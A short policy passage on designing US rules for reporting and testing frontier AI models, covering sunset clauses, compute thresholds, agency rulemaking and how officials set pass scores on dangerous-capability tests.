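Sunset clauses put more pressure on legislators to reconsider a poor measure, because the measure ends if they do nothing. But Congress can miss a renewal deadline, as it has with the Defense Production Act. If the whole reporting duty expired, companies could stop reporting while legislators argued over the threshold. It would be safer to let only the department's changes expire. If the department lowered the threshold to 3 × 10^25 for three years and then failed to renew the change, the threshold would return to 10^26 and the reporting duty would continue.

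The most promising design is probably a statute that fixes the duties and lets the department adjust the numbers. Congress would require developers to report and test dangerous models, and would decide who receives the reports and what penalties apply. The department could change the compute threshold within a range and update the tests through public rulemaking. The flood insurance programme already works this way, with the duty in a statute and the 1% flood standard in an agency rule.

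Even under this division, officials choose the passing score for each test. If they set the score for a hacking test too low, developers will have to treat ordinary coding models as dangerous, but if they set it too high, a model could be very good at breaking into computers and still escape the full requirements. Congress could reduce that discretion by describing the abilities it is worried about and requiring the department to publish its reasons for each score, even if the test questions stay secret.
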